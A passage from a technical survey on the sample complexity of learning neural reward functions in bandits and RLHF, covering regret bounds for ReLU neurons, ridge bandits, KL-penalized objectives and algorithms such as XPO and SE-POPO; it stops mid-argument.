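Each term is a neuron that is never negative on the cube, so the reward is one minus a maximum of $d$ penalties. This reward is concave and 1-Lipschitz. It equals 1 at the corner $x=v$. Every other corner has reward 0 because a single wrong sign produces the full penalty.

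Under a uniform prior, posterior sampling plays only corners, since the best response to each sign list is the matching corner. Without noise, each wrong corner rules out only itself, so at $d=20$ the learner tries about 524,000 wrong corners on average and loses 1 each time. The learner could find the signs much faster by setting one coordinate to 1 and the others to 0. The reward is then $1/2$ if that coordinate's hidden sign is positive and 0 if it is negative, so twenty such trials, one per coordinate, reveal the whole list with a total loss of at most 20.

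The coefficients disagree here even though every reward function is concave:

| Quantity at $d=20$, rewards without noise | Value |
|---|---|
| GEC with greedy data collection, at scale $\varepsilon=0.1$ | at least 210,000 |
| Information ratio of posterior sampling, first round | about 70,000 |
| Information ratio of testing one coordinate, first round | about 0.8 |
| DEC, for guesses within the class | at most $80/\gamma$ |

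The strategy from the cheating-code problem also bounds the DEC here, except that with probability $4d/\gamma$ it tests a random coordinate instead of using the cheating responses. Like posterior sampling, optimism fails, because every sign list gives a reward of 1 at its own corner.

The cube also shows why the GEC argument for one neuron does not extend to maxima. At a wrong corner some true neuron is still active, but the learner sees only the largest penalty and cannot tell which neuron produced it, so the observation no longer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights.

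With $k$ neurons, the same construction on $k$ coordinates produces $2^k$ corners, so it does not rule out good performance when $k$ is small. The ridge theorems do not apply to sums of penalizing neurons with different directions, and a failure on general convex losses need not occur on such sums. The DEC still guarantees that some algorithm has polynomial regret on a convex response set, but it is not known whether posterior sampling does.

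Bakhtiari and colleagues also find that the standard information-theoretic argument cannot give a regret bound better than $d^{1.5}\sqrt T$ for general convex losses, whatever the exploration strategy. This limit does not apply to ridge functions, such as a single neuron, for which Lattimore proved a bound of $d\sqrt T$ with the same kind of argument.

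## Single neurons and one-hidden-layer networks without bias terms

The neuron that rewards a small region is hard to learn because its bias switches it off almost everywhere. Without the bias, the reward is

$$f_\theta(a)=\max\{\langle\theta,a\rangle,\,0\},$$

which is positive on half of all directions. If $\theta$ has length 1 and the responses fill the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, this neuron is about as easy to learn as a linear reward. Sums of such neurons also have polynomial regret bounds, though with enormous constants. However, a constant feature or a second hidden layer can take over the role of the bias, and the exponential difficulty then returns.

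### One neuron and pairs of opposite responses

A neuron without a bias satisfies $f_\theta(a)-f_\theta(-a)=\langle\theta,a\rangle$, so a learner that plays both $a$ and $-a$ gets a linear measurement of $\theta$. With preference feedback, one comparison is enough, because under the Bradley–Terry model $a$ beats $-a$ with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,a\rangle)$, which is an ordinary logistic model.

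This identity gives a bound on the DEC in the squared-error game. Let $\hat\theta$ be the learner's guess, also of length 1. The learner plays $\hat\theta$ with probability $1-2d/\gamma$ and otherwise plays a random coordinate vector $e_i$ or its negative.

1. Playing $\hat\theta$ loses at most $1-\langle\theta,\hat\theta\rangle=\tfrac12\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$, and an exploratory response loses at most 1.
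2. The squared errors of the guess at $e_i$ and $-e_i$ add up to at least $\tfrac12(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2$. Averaged over all $2d$ exploratory responses, the squared error is at least $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2/(4d)$.
3. The information term is therefore at least $\gamma\cdot\frac{2d}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2}{4d}=\tfrac12\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$, which cancels the loss from playing $\hat\theta$.

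Only the exploration loss remains, so the DEC is at most $2d/\gamma$. If the guess is a mixture of neurons, a similar argument gives $8d/\gamma$. At $d=100$, the $2d/\gamma$ bound falls below $1/8$ once $\gamma$ exceeds 1,600, while the DEC of the biased neuron stays above $1/8$ until $\gamma$ is about 89,000.

The GEC is also small if the learner collects its data with the same exploratory responses. Steps 1 and 2 bound each overestimate by $2d$ times the average squared error, and summing over rounds gives a GEC of at most $2d(1+\ln T)$. As in the cheating-code problem, the resulting regret bound leaves out the loss from the exploratory plays. There seems to be no published bound for greedy data collection.

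The same is true of the information ratio of posterior sampling, although its value in the first round is easy to calculate. Under a uniform prior and Gaussian noise of variance 1, this value is about 540 for $d=100$ and grows in proportion to $d$. The ratio may be larger in later rounds. Li's theorem on posterior sampling does not apply because it covers convex losses, and the loss is concave when a neuron's output is the reward.

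The eluder dimension is still exponential. The construction uses responses of the form $(u,1)/\sqrt2$, where $u$ is a unit vector in $d$ dimensions, and gives neuron $i$ a weight vector proportional to $(u_i,-\tfrac12)$, so the last coordinate acts as a bias. If the vectors $u_i$ are at least 60 degrees apart, neuron $i$ gives a reward of about 0.32 to the response built from $u_i$ and zero to the others. In 101 dimensions these neurons form a needle class with at least 268,000 members. A learner that can play any point in the ball is not confined to these responses.

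If all responses share a constant feature, the learner is confined in this way, and its problem is again that of a neuron with a bias. This matters for reward models built on a language model's features, because an answer with features $\phi$ rarely has a counterpart with features $-\phi$. Removing the network's bias term therefore guarantees little unless the available responses are also roughly symmetric.

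### Other activations and the cost of finding a direction

*Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards of the form $f(\langle\theta,a\rangle)$, where $f$ is known, $\theta$ is on the unit sphere and the response $a$ is in the unit ball. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The paper assumes that $f(0)=0$, $f(1)=1$ and $|f|\le1$, and that $f$ is either increasing everywhere or even and increasing on $[0,1]$. A single neuron without a bias is one example.

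Learning has two phases. During the *burn-in period*, the learner looks for a response whose inner product with $\theta$ is at least $1/2$. If the slope of $f$ is bounded away from zero near 1, the learner can then explore around that response and treat the problem as linear, with regret of order $d\sqrt T$. The length of the burn-in period depends on how flat $f$ is near zero, because a random direction has an inner product of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta$.

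For smooth $f$, up to logarithmic factors, the number of rounds in the burn-in period is

$$\text{at most } d\int_{1/\sqrt d}^{1/2}\frac{d(x^2)}{\max_{y\le x}\big[f(y)-f(y-1/\sqrt d)\big]^2}\quad\text{and at least}\quad d\int_{\sqrt{c\log T/d}}^{1/2}\frac{d(x^2)}{f(x)^2},$$

where $y$ is at least $1/\sqrt d$. The lower bound is for even or odd $f$, with a similar version for other functions. The variable $x$ is the inner product reached so far, and each integral adds up the cost of increasing it.

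For the cubic $f(x)=x^3$, both bounds are of order $d^3$. At $d=100$, a random direction with inner product 0.1 has a reward of 0.001, so the learner must play it about a million times before the standard error is as small as the reward. Testing every new direction this way would take on the order of $d^4$, or 100 million, rounds in total.

Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm makes later tests cheaper. It collects perpendicular directions that each have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta$, combines them into one response, and tests each new direction by adding it to and subtracting it from that combination. The cubic is steeper there:

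| Directions found | Inner product of their combination | Change in reward from a shift of 0.1 | Plays needed to see the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.03 | about 1,100 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.075 | about 180 |

The changes in the last two rows use the slope of the cubic, and the table omits constants. After $i$ directions, the number of rounds needed for the next one falls roughly like $d^3/i^2$, so the total is of order $d^3$. Regret is therefore of order $\min\{T,\,d^3+d\sqrt T\}$, which is the best possible up to logarithms. At $d=100$, regret grows linearly for about a million rounds, stays near one million until about 100 million rounds, and then grows like $100\sqrt T$.

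The lower bound comes from a limit on how fast the learner can gain information. A response with inner product $\varepsilon$ requires roughly $d\varepsilon^2$ nats of information about $\theta$, but a learner that has reached $\varepsilon$ gains at most about $f(\varepsilon)^2/2$ nats per round. For the cubic, $\varepsilon^2$ therefore grows by at most order $\varepsilon^6/d$ per round, so moving $\varepsilon$ away from its starting value of $1/\sqrt d$ takes on the order of $d^3$ rounds. With ordinary mutual information, the bound on the probability of a lucky guess in each round is too weak for this argument to hold over many rounds. Rajaraman and colleagues instead use a measure based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which makes the bound exponentially small.

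For $f(x)=|x|^p$, the burn-in phase takes on the order of $d^p$ rounds when $p\ge2$. For smaller $p$ it takes at most $d^2$, no longer than the learning phase. The burn-in is therefore polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $p$, but with $d=100$ and $p=10$ it takes about $10^{20}$ rounds. If $f$ is zero up to some threshold, as for the biased neuron, the lower bound becomes exponential in $d$.

These results depend on the length of $\theta$ and on the response set. If $\theta$ may be shorter than 1, the best regret for the cubic rises to order $\sqrt{d^3T}$, which is ten times the regret for length 1 when $d=100$ and $T=10^8$. The algorithm also has to play arbitrary combinations of responses, which a fixed list of responses does not allow. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for some finite lists the burn-in is still of order $d^p$ when $p\ge2$, if the list has at least about $d^p$ responses.

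### How optimism fails on the cubic

An optimistic learner gains little from the directions it has already found, because almost every direction far from those it has tried could still have reward 1 while all observed rewards are close to zero. It therefore keeps trying new ones. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with unfavourable tie-breaking, the optimistic algorithm based on the eluder dimension needs on the order of $d^{p+1}$ rounds for $f(x)=|x|^p$, up to logarithms. For the cubic this is $d^4$, a factor of $d$ more than necessary.

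The GEC shows the same loss. Suppose the hypotheses are a long sequence of random directions and the learner collects data greedily. Each hypothesis overestimates its own response by about 1, but its mean squared error on an earlier response is only about $30/d^3$. The GEC is therefore at least about $d^3/15$, or 67,000 at $d=100$. If the confidence set has width of order $d$, the resulting regret bound is at least of order $d^2\sqrt T$, which is vacuous until $T$ reaches order $d^4$.

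### How loose DEC bounds are in the dimension

Rajaraman and colleagues criticize DEC bounds for being potentially loose in $d$ on both sides, even where they have the right dependence on $T$. The upper bound uses only an estimator's total error and ignores how the estimator makes its predictions. For the cubic, an estimator could predict zero for every response. Its squared error in each round of the search is about $1/d^3$, so its total error stays below the permitted order $d$ for about $d^4$ rounds. The learner gets no useful guidance during those rounds, although the raw rewards would have revealed a good direction after $d^3$ rounds. This example rules out a better general guarantee for such methods, but a particular estimator may still do better.

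The DEC leads to the same figure. If the reference model is a uniform mixture of all directions, the learner's guess is zero everywhere. Whatever the learner plays, it then loses about 1 on average, and the average squared error of the zero guess is at most about $15/d^3$. The DEC is therefore at least $1/2$ until $\gamma$ reaches about $d^3/30$. Estimation-to-Decisions adds $\gamma$ times an estimation error of order $d$, so its bound is vacuous before order $d^4$ rounds.

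The lower bound on regret, by contrast, is too small by a factor of $\sqrt d$ for linear rewards. Its proof compares the reference model with one alternative at a time, so it does not account for the regret from estimating all $d$ coordinates of $\theta$ together.

The ridge results are consistent with the claim by Foster and colleagues that the DEC limits the performance of every algorithm and shows whether regret can grow more slowly than $T$. A factor of $d$ matters a great deal to anyone paying for comparisons, but it cannot turn a polynomial number of comparisons into an exponential one.

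### Several neurons without biases

Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, prove the first regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that does not assume a small effective dimension. Their reward is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k\max\{\langle\theta_i,x\rangle,0\},$$

where responses lie on the unit sphere. Every $\theta_i$ has length 1, every output weight is 1, and any two neurons differ by at least some $\alpha_0>0$, even after a change of sign. For comparison, they cite a bound by Kassraie and Krause, based on the neural tangent kernel, of order $T^{(2d-1)/(2d)}$. At $d=100$ that is $T^{0.995}$, so halving the guaranteed average regret takes $2^{200}$ times as many rounds.

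The algorithm, OFU-ReLU, works in three steps:

1. It plays random responses for $t_0$ rounds and fits a network of the same form by least squares. A good fit has to place a neuron near each true one, because no linear function can imitate the kink where a neuron switches on.
2. It freezes the fitted on–off pattern. Where the pattern is correct, the reward is linear in $kd$ features. The fit may reverse the sign of a neuron, but $\max\{z,0\}=z+\max\{-z,0\}$, so the error is linear and another $kd$ features absorb it.
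3. It runs an optimistic linear algorithm on these $2kd$ features, restricted to responses that are not too close to any fitted kink.

The last step works only if the best response $x^\star$ is itself far enough from every kink. Xu and colleagues call the smallest value of $|\langle\theta_i,x^\star\rangle|$ the gap $\nu_*$ and prove regret of order

$$k^{14}d^3\max\{\nu_*^{-8},\,d^4\}+kd\sqrt T,$$

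up to logarithms. They show that $\nu_*$ is positive but give no lower bound, so the first term could in principle hide an exponential.

This is impossible. The highest reward $R$ is the maximum length of the sum of any subset of the neurons, and $x^\star$ points along the sum $s$ of the active neurons. Adding an inactive neuron to $s$ cannot make it longer, so $\|s+\theta_i\|^2\le R^2$, which gives $\langle\theta_i,x^\star\rangle\le-1/(2R)$. Removing an active neuron cannot make $s$ longer, so $\langle\theta_i,x^\star\rangle\ge1/(2R)$ for active neurons. Since $R\le k$, the gap is at least $1/(2k)$.

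The learner can therefore set the gap to $1/(2k)$ in advance. Xu and colleagues instead propose a second algorithm that starts from a guess of the gap and lowers it in batches. With their suggested settings and an initial guess of 1, the regret bound for the early batches contains a factor of up to $(2k)^{32}$, or about $4\times10^{41}$ for ten neurons. The published bound leaves this factor out because it does not grow with $T$.

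A constant also hides the bound's dependence on the separation $\alpha_0$. The proof requires a number of random plays proportional to $\alpha_0^{-8}$, so the bound becomes very large when two neurons are nearly identical. This may be an artifact of the method, since the learner only needs to know the network's reward, not identify each neuron.

None of these terms is exponential in $d$ or $k$ for fixed $\alpha_0$, but the numerical constants are very large. The conditions in the proof require at least $2\times10^{30}\,k^{13}d^7$ random plays, not counting logarithmic factors. For two neurons in ten dimensions, this is more than $10^{41}$.

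Xu and colleagues used 20 random plays in their experiment. They drew 1,000 responses from the sphere in each of 1,000 rounds, added Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 and averaged over 50 trials. OFU-ReLU had much lower regret than a linear algorithm and three versions of NeuralUCB, one of which used the true network structure. This suggests that OFU-ReLU needs far less exploration than the theorem requires. The comparison is weaker evidence against NeuralUCB, which trains by gradient descent and, as Xu and colleagues note, usually runs for around 10,000 rounds.

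Positive output weights matter more than the paper suggests. Xu and colleagues remark that most of their proofs extend to weights of $\pm1$, but the gap can vanish with such weights. If one neuron adds to the reward, another subtracts from it, and the angle between them is acute, the best response lies on the second neuron's kink, so Step 3 excludes it.

### What the regret bound implies for the coefficients

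With $\nu_*\ge1/(2k)$, the regret bound has the form $B+kd\sqrt T$, where $B$ is polynomial in $k$ and $d$ for fixed $\alpha_0$. Since the localized DEC gives a lower bound on regret, this upper bound on regret also bounds the localized DEC from above. For $\gamma\ge2B$, choosing $T=(\gamma/(2kd))^2$ makes the regret at most $\gamma$, so the localized DEC is at most of order $k^2d^2/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial factor from scaling rewards to $[0,1]$.

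This inference does not cover reference models whose best reward is far below that of the true network, because localization excludes them. It also does not recover the original regret bound. Even if the same estimate held without localization, Estimation-to-Decisions would multiply it by an estimation error of order $kd$ under the square root, which would make the regret bound about 32 times as large for $k=10$ and $d=100$.

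The OFU-ReLU result also gives no bound on the GEC with greedy data collection or on the information ratio of posterior sampling, because OFU-ReLU starts with random plays that neither a greedy learner nor a posterior sampler would make. Both quantities may still be polynomial for these networks, but nobody seems to have proved it.

### Unknown activations

Recent work drops the assumption that the learner knows $f$. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Single Index Bandits*, obtain regret of order $\sqrt T$ for an unknown increasing function. For functions that need not be monotone, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, prove that the best possible rate is $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) notes that the squared error in estimating a function of smoothness $\beta$ falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$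 if the learner knows that the reward depends on a single direction, and like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ otherwise. At $\beta=1$ and $d=100$, halving the squared error takes about three times as much data with this knowledge and $2^{51}$ times as much without it.

Dey and colleagues find the direction from random feature vectors with a known density. For standard Gaussian features $x$ and observed reward $y$, their estimator uses the identity

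$$\mathbb E[y\,x]=\mu_*\theta,\qquad \mu_*=\mathbb E\big[f'(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big].$$

A ReLU without a bias has $\mu_*=1/2$, so the average points clearly towards $\theta$. The theorem treats $\mu_*$ as a positive constant, but a bias can make it very small. A Gaussian vector in 100 dimensions has length about 10, so a threshold of $1/2$ on the unit sphere corresponds to a threshold of 5 for Gaussian inputs. Then $\mu_*$ is about $3\times10^{-7}$, and the required sample size grows like $1/\mu_*^2$. Even with a favourable $\mu_*$, the exploration phase lasts of order $d^2T^{2/3}$ rounds, so it ends before the run does only if $T$ exceeds $d^6$.

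### A second hidden layer

A second layer can rebuild the bias from neurons that have none. Let the first layer compute $|\langle w_i,x\rangle|$ for a fixed set of random directions $w_i$, using two opposite neurons for each. With a large enough multiple of $d$ directions, a rescaled average $S(x)$ of these values is within 10% of the length of $x$ for all $x$ at once. Two more first-layer neurons supply $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, and a neuron in the second layer computes

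$$\max\{\langle\theta,x\rangle-\tfrac12S(x),\,0\}.$$

On the unit sphere, this reward is positive only where $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is at least 0.45, and at $x=\theta$ it is at least 0.45. At $d=400$, a fixed response has positive reward for at most about one direction $\theta$ in $4\times10^{17}$. The biased neuron's lower bounds on the DEC, the GEC and the information ratio therefore also hold for this reward, with a slightly smaller exponent. Two hidden layers of polynomial width can thus make all three exponential without bias terms.

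Positive results for deeper networks need a good starting point. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a learner that fits a linear head to pre-trained features. Its error bound contains a misspecification term, the average difference between the pre-trained and true features in the direction of the true output weights. When the pre-trained features are close to the true ones, this term is small and the problem is nearly linear. Otherwise, more data for the head does not remove the error, and the learner has to explore the features themselves.

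## Any reward network under a penalty for leaving the reference model

A learner that can choose any response may need an exponentially long search even if the reward is a single biased neuron. Preference training of language models usually adds a penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the language model before preference training. Under this penalty, coverability and all three newer coefficients are bounded for every reward network, including transformers. The bounds do not depend on the dimension or the number of responses, but they grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

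### The penalized objective and its optimal policy

Write $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy gives response $a$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model. The usual objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r^\star(x,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\Big].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero if the two agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence.

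The best policy for a reward function $r$ has a closed form. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi_r(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z_r},\qquad Z_r=\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z_r$. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the value of any policy $\pi$ under $r$ is

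$$\beta\log Z_r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The divergence is never negative and is zero only at $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. The loss from playing another policy is exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_r$.

Now let rewards lie in $[0,R]$. The factor $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ is then at most $e^{R/\beta}$, and $Z_r$ is at least 1, so

$$\frac{\pi_r(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\le e^{R/\beta}$$

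for every response and every reward function. At $R/\beta=5$ the limit is about 148, and at $R/\beta=20$ it is about 485 million. Suppose that $R/\beta=5$ and only one response earns $R$, while the rest earn nothing. If the reference model produces that response once in 1,000 answers, the optimal policy produces it in about 13% of answers. If the reference model produces it once in a billion answers, the optimal policy still produces it less than once in six million.

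This limit also bounds coverability, the smallest $C$ for which $C$ times some fixed distribution dominates every policy under consideration. The reference model can serve as that distribution, so coverability is at most $e^{R/\beta}$ for every reward class.

When the class is unrestricted and the reference model is uniform over $A$ responses, the exact value of coverability is

$$\frac{A\,e^{R/\beta}}{A+e^{R/\beta}-1}.$$

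With eight responses and $R/\beta=5$, this bound is 7.6, which hardly improves on the bound of 8 from counting responses. With a million responses, it is 148. The penalty matters when the number of responses is much larger than $e^{R/\beta}$, as it is for free-form text.

### Bounds on the three coefficients

We set $R=1$. The predicted and real values in the GEC inequality contain the same penalty, so it cancels and only the error in the reward remains. The coverability argument for short candidate lists also applies here, with $e^{1/\beta}$ in place of $A$. If prompts come from a fixed distribution, the GEC is at most $2e^{1/\beta}\ln T$ once $T$ exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.2$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 4,100.

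For posterior sampling, the learner draws a reward function $f$ from the posterior and samples a response from $\pi_f$. The decoupling inequality that produced the bound $A/2$ contains a sum, over responses, of the highest probability that any policy assigns to each. If policies always play their top-ranked response, that sum can be as large as $A$. Here it equals the coverability on the prompt, so the information ratio is at most $e^{1/\beta}/2$, or 74 at $\beta=0.2$. (The information in this ratio is about the reward function and not only about the best response.)

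The DEC bound also explains why penalized problems can have much smaller regret. Let the learner sample from $\pi_{\hat f}$, the optimal policy for its guess $\hat f$, and write $\Delta=r^\star-\hat f$. From the formula for the loss, the regret on the prompt is

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\hat f}}\big[e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\hat f}}[\Delta(a)].$$

Two elementary inequalities turn this into a squared error. First, $\log z\le z-1$. Second, $(e^u-1-u)/u^2$ increases with $u$, and $\Delta/\beta$ never exceeds $1/\beta$. Together they give

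$$\text{regret}\le K_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\hat f}}\big[\Delta(a)^2\big],\qquad K_\beta=\beta\Big(e^{1/\beta}-1-\frac1\beta\Big).$$

In the squared-error game, the information term therefore cancels the regret when $\gamma \ge K_\beta$, so the DEC is at most zero. For smaller $\gamma$, the DEC is at most $K_\beta/\gamma$. The learner needs no exploration bonus, because sampling from its current best policy already produces the data that would correct its mistakes.

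Summed over rounds, regret is at most $K_\beta$ times the total estimation error, even if an adversary chooses the prompts. At $\beta=0.2$, $K_\beta$ is about 28.5, so if the total estimation error is 100, regret is at most 2,850 over any number of rounds. At $\beta=0.05$, $K_\beta$ is about 24 million. When the feedback is comparisons, the learner can draw both responses from $\pi_{\hat f}$, and the same calculation gives a constant of order $\kappa^2\beta e^{2/\beta}$, where $\kappa$ measures how flat the sigmoid gets.

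### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, present an algorithm for weak penalties, where $e^{R/\beta}$ is too large to be useful. Their algorithm, XPO, modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the formula for the reward in terms of $\pi_r$. The unknown $\log Z_r$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it drops out of reward differences, and every policy $\pi$ implies a prediction for each comparison:

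$$\Pr(a\text{ beats }a')=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a')}\Big).$$

In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and asks a person to compare them. It then picks the policy that minimizes the DPO loss plus a small multiple of the summed log-probabilities of the reference model's responses.

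That extra term makes the learner optimistic. For the optimal policy under $r$,

$$\beta\log\pi_r(a)=\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)+r(a)-\beta\log Z_r .$$

Lowering the left side on the reference model's responses favours reward functions with a large $\beta\log Z_r$ relative to the reward of those responses. Since $\beta\log Z_r$ is the value of the best policy under $r$, this biases the learner towards reward functions that predict a large improvement over the reference model.

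The coefficient in the theorem is coverability, taken over whole responses. If the policy class contains the optimal policy and all log-ratios to the reference model are at most $V/\beta$ in size, then after $T$ comparisons the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For the policies $\pi_r$, $V=R$ suffices. Xie and co-authors note that coverability is at most $e^{V/\beta}$ and can be far smaller, because the reference model may be a poor choice of covering distribution. They verify no neural class beyond this general bound. An appendix replaces coverability with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which also covers linear problems.

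The bound is loose even under a fairly strong penalty. Ignoring constants, with $R=V=1$, $\beta=0.2$, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}=148$ and a logarithmic term equal to 100, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 220 billion comparisons. XPO has its advantage at small $\beta$, where coverability can stay moderate while $e^{R/\beta}$ becomes very large.

Xie and colleagues show that deliberate exploration is necessary there. They study Online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and adds no bonus, on a problem with only two responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least $1/8$. At $\beta=0.01$ that is about 134,000 rounds, although coverability is at most 2. The reference model almost never produces the better response, so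 the learner almost never sees it. Sampling without a bonus can therefore require a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$, although the exponent in $K_\beta$ may be too large.

XPO's objective is not convex in general, which makes it hard to optimize, and Xie and co-authors expect the difficulty to grow as $\beta$ approaches zero. In a small experiment, XPO matched DPO variants while using much less preference data.

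### Two different exponential factors

The factor $e^{2R}$ in the XPO bound has nothing to do with the penalty. Like $\kappa$, it comes from the flat part of the sigmoid. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of winning, so changing the units of reward cannot remove this factor. The two exponentials can move in opposite directions:

| | $R=10$, $\beta=2$ | $R=1$, $\beta=0.05$ |
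|---|---|---|
| Coverage bound $e^{R/\beta}$ | 148 | 485 million |
| Sigmoid factor $e^{2R}$ | 485 million | 7.4 |

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence on $R$ by changing which responses the person compares, disproving Xie and co-authors' claim that this dependence is intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the best response has reward 10 and the learner's current response has reward 7. Against a response with reward 0, the best response wins 99.995% of the time and the current one 99.91%, so telling them apart takes many comparisons. Against a response with reward 6.5, they win 97% and 62% of the time, so far fewer comparisons are needed.

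The SE-POPO algorithm therefore improves the opponent in about $R$ stages. In each stage, the learner explores optimistically to maximize its win rate against a fixed opponent. If the opponent is poor, a high win rate guarantees a policy better than the opponent by a constant amount, and this policy becomes the next opponent. Once the learner's response is at most 1 better in reward than the opponent's, a lemma bounds the loss in reward by $20R$ times the loss in win probability, with no exponential factor.

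The resulting number of comparisons is of order $dR^7\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. At $R=10$, $R^7$ is $10^7$, while $e^{4R}$, the squared sigmoid factor in the XPO bound, is about $2\times10^{17}$.

This result still contains $e^{R/\beta}$, which grows without limit because Chen and colleagues let $\beta$ shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. The bound on exploration comes from $d$, the number of features in an assumed linear model of the win probabilities, rather than from the penalty. Any finite reward class fits such a model, up to rescaling, if each function gets its own feature, but $d$ is then the number of functions, which can be exponential for a network. Chen and colleagues also claim an extension to general classes through Zhong and colleagues' generalized eluder coefficient (GEC), but it would require a bound on the GEC, and they give none for neural rewards.

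They also tested the choice of opponent by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. After three iterations, the trained model beat the initial model 91% of the time if its training data compared two of its own responses, and 89% if the second response came from the initial model. The text reports a much larger difference in average reward, also in favour of the first method. The table shows the opposite for the third iteration, but the main results suggest that two entries were swapped. In the main comparison on held-out prompts, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Those gaps are small, and the tested version of SE-POPO left out part of the exploration bonus to save computation.

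### Regret that grows logarithmically

Without a penalty, regret typically grows like $\sqrt T$. The penalty can reduce this to $\log T$ because the loss per round is then roughly proportional to the squared error in the estimated rewards when the error is small. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.3 and $\beta=0.2$. A learner that overestimates the gap by 0.1 loses 0.0030 per round, while one that overestimates it by 0.05 loses 0.0008, about a quarter as much. Squared errors typically fall like $1/t$ as data accumulate, so the total loss grows like $\log T$.

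*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved logarithmic regret for an optimistic learner with reward feedback. Its bound uses a version of the eluder dimension that sums the squared size of each surprise, capped at 1, instead of counting surprises. Among later papers, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* dropped optimism, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the KL divergence with a broad family of penalties. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) unified optimism and posterior sampling, and Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension.

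For rewards in $[0,1]$, $N$ reward functions and up to constants, the bounds are:

| Work | Regret | What must be small | Classes verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | $e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\log(NT/\delta)$ | eluder dimension $d_E$ of preferences or reward differences | none in the main text |
| Wu and colleagues | $\tfrac1\beta\,c_f\,d_E\log(NT/\delta)$ | eluder dimension $d_E$ of reward differences | linear rewards |
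| Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh | $\min\{\sqrt{DT},\,D/\beta\}$, up to logarithms | $D$, the squared eluder coefficient times an estimation term | separate responses, linear, sparse linear, generalized linear |
| Wang and colleagues | $\tfrac1\beta e^{2/\beta}\log T\log(NT/\delta)$ | only $\log N$ | every finite class |

None of the first three papers verifies its condition for a neural class. A quantity such as $d_E$ is always finite over $T$ rounds because each round adds at most 1, but if it grows in proportion to $T$, the logarithmic bound is useless.

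#### Greedy sampling

The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* fits a model to all past comparisons, then samples one response from the optimal policy for that model and a second from the reference model. Every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's, so the learner never completely stops trying a response. The result also covers cyclic preferences, which have no underlying reward. For these, the learner plays the equilibrium of a penalized two-player game.

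The proof uses the eluder dimension to add up the remaining uncertainty over rounds. The experiments use linear models with six responses, so they give no evidence about neural rewards. In these experiments, greedy sampling has slightly higher regret than optimistic sampling.

#### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang and colleagues avoid the eluder dimension by comparing policies directly. Their learner observes rewards, fits the class by least squares and samples from the optimal policy for the fit. The argument takes three steps:

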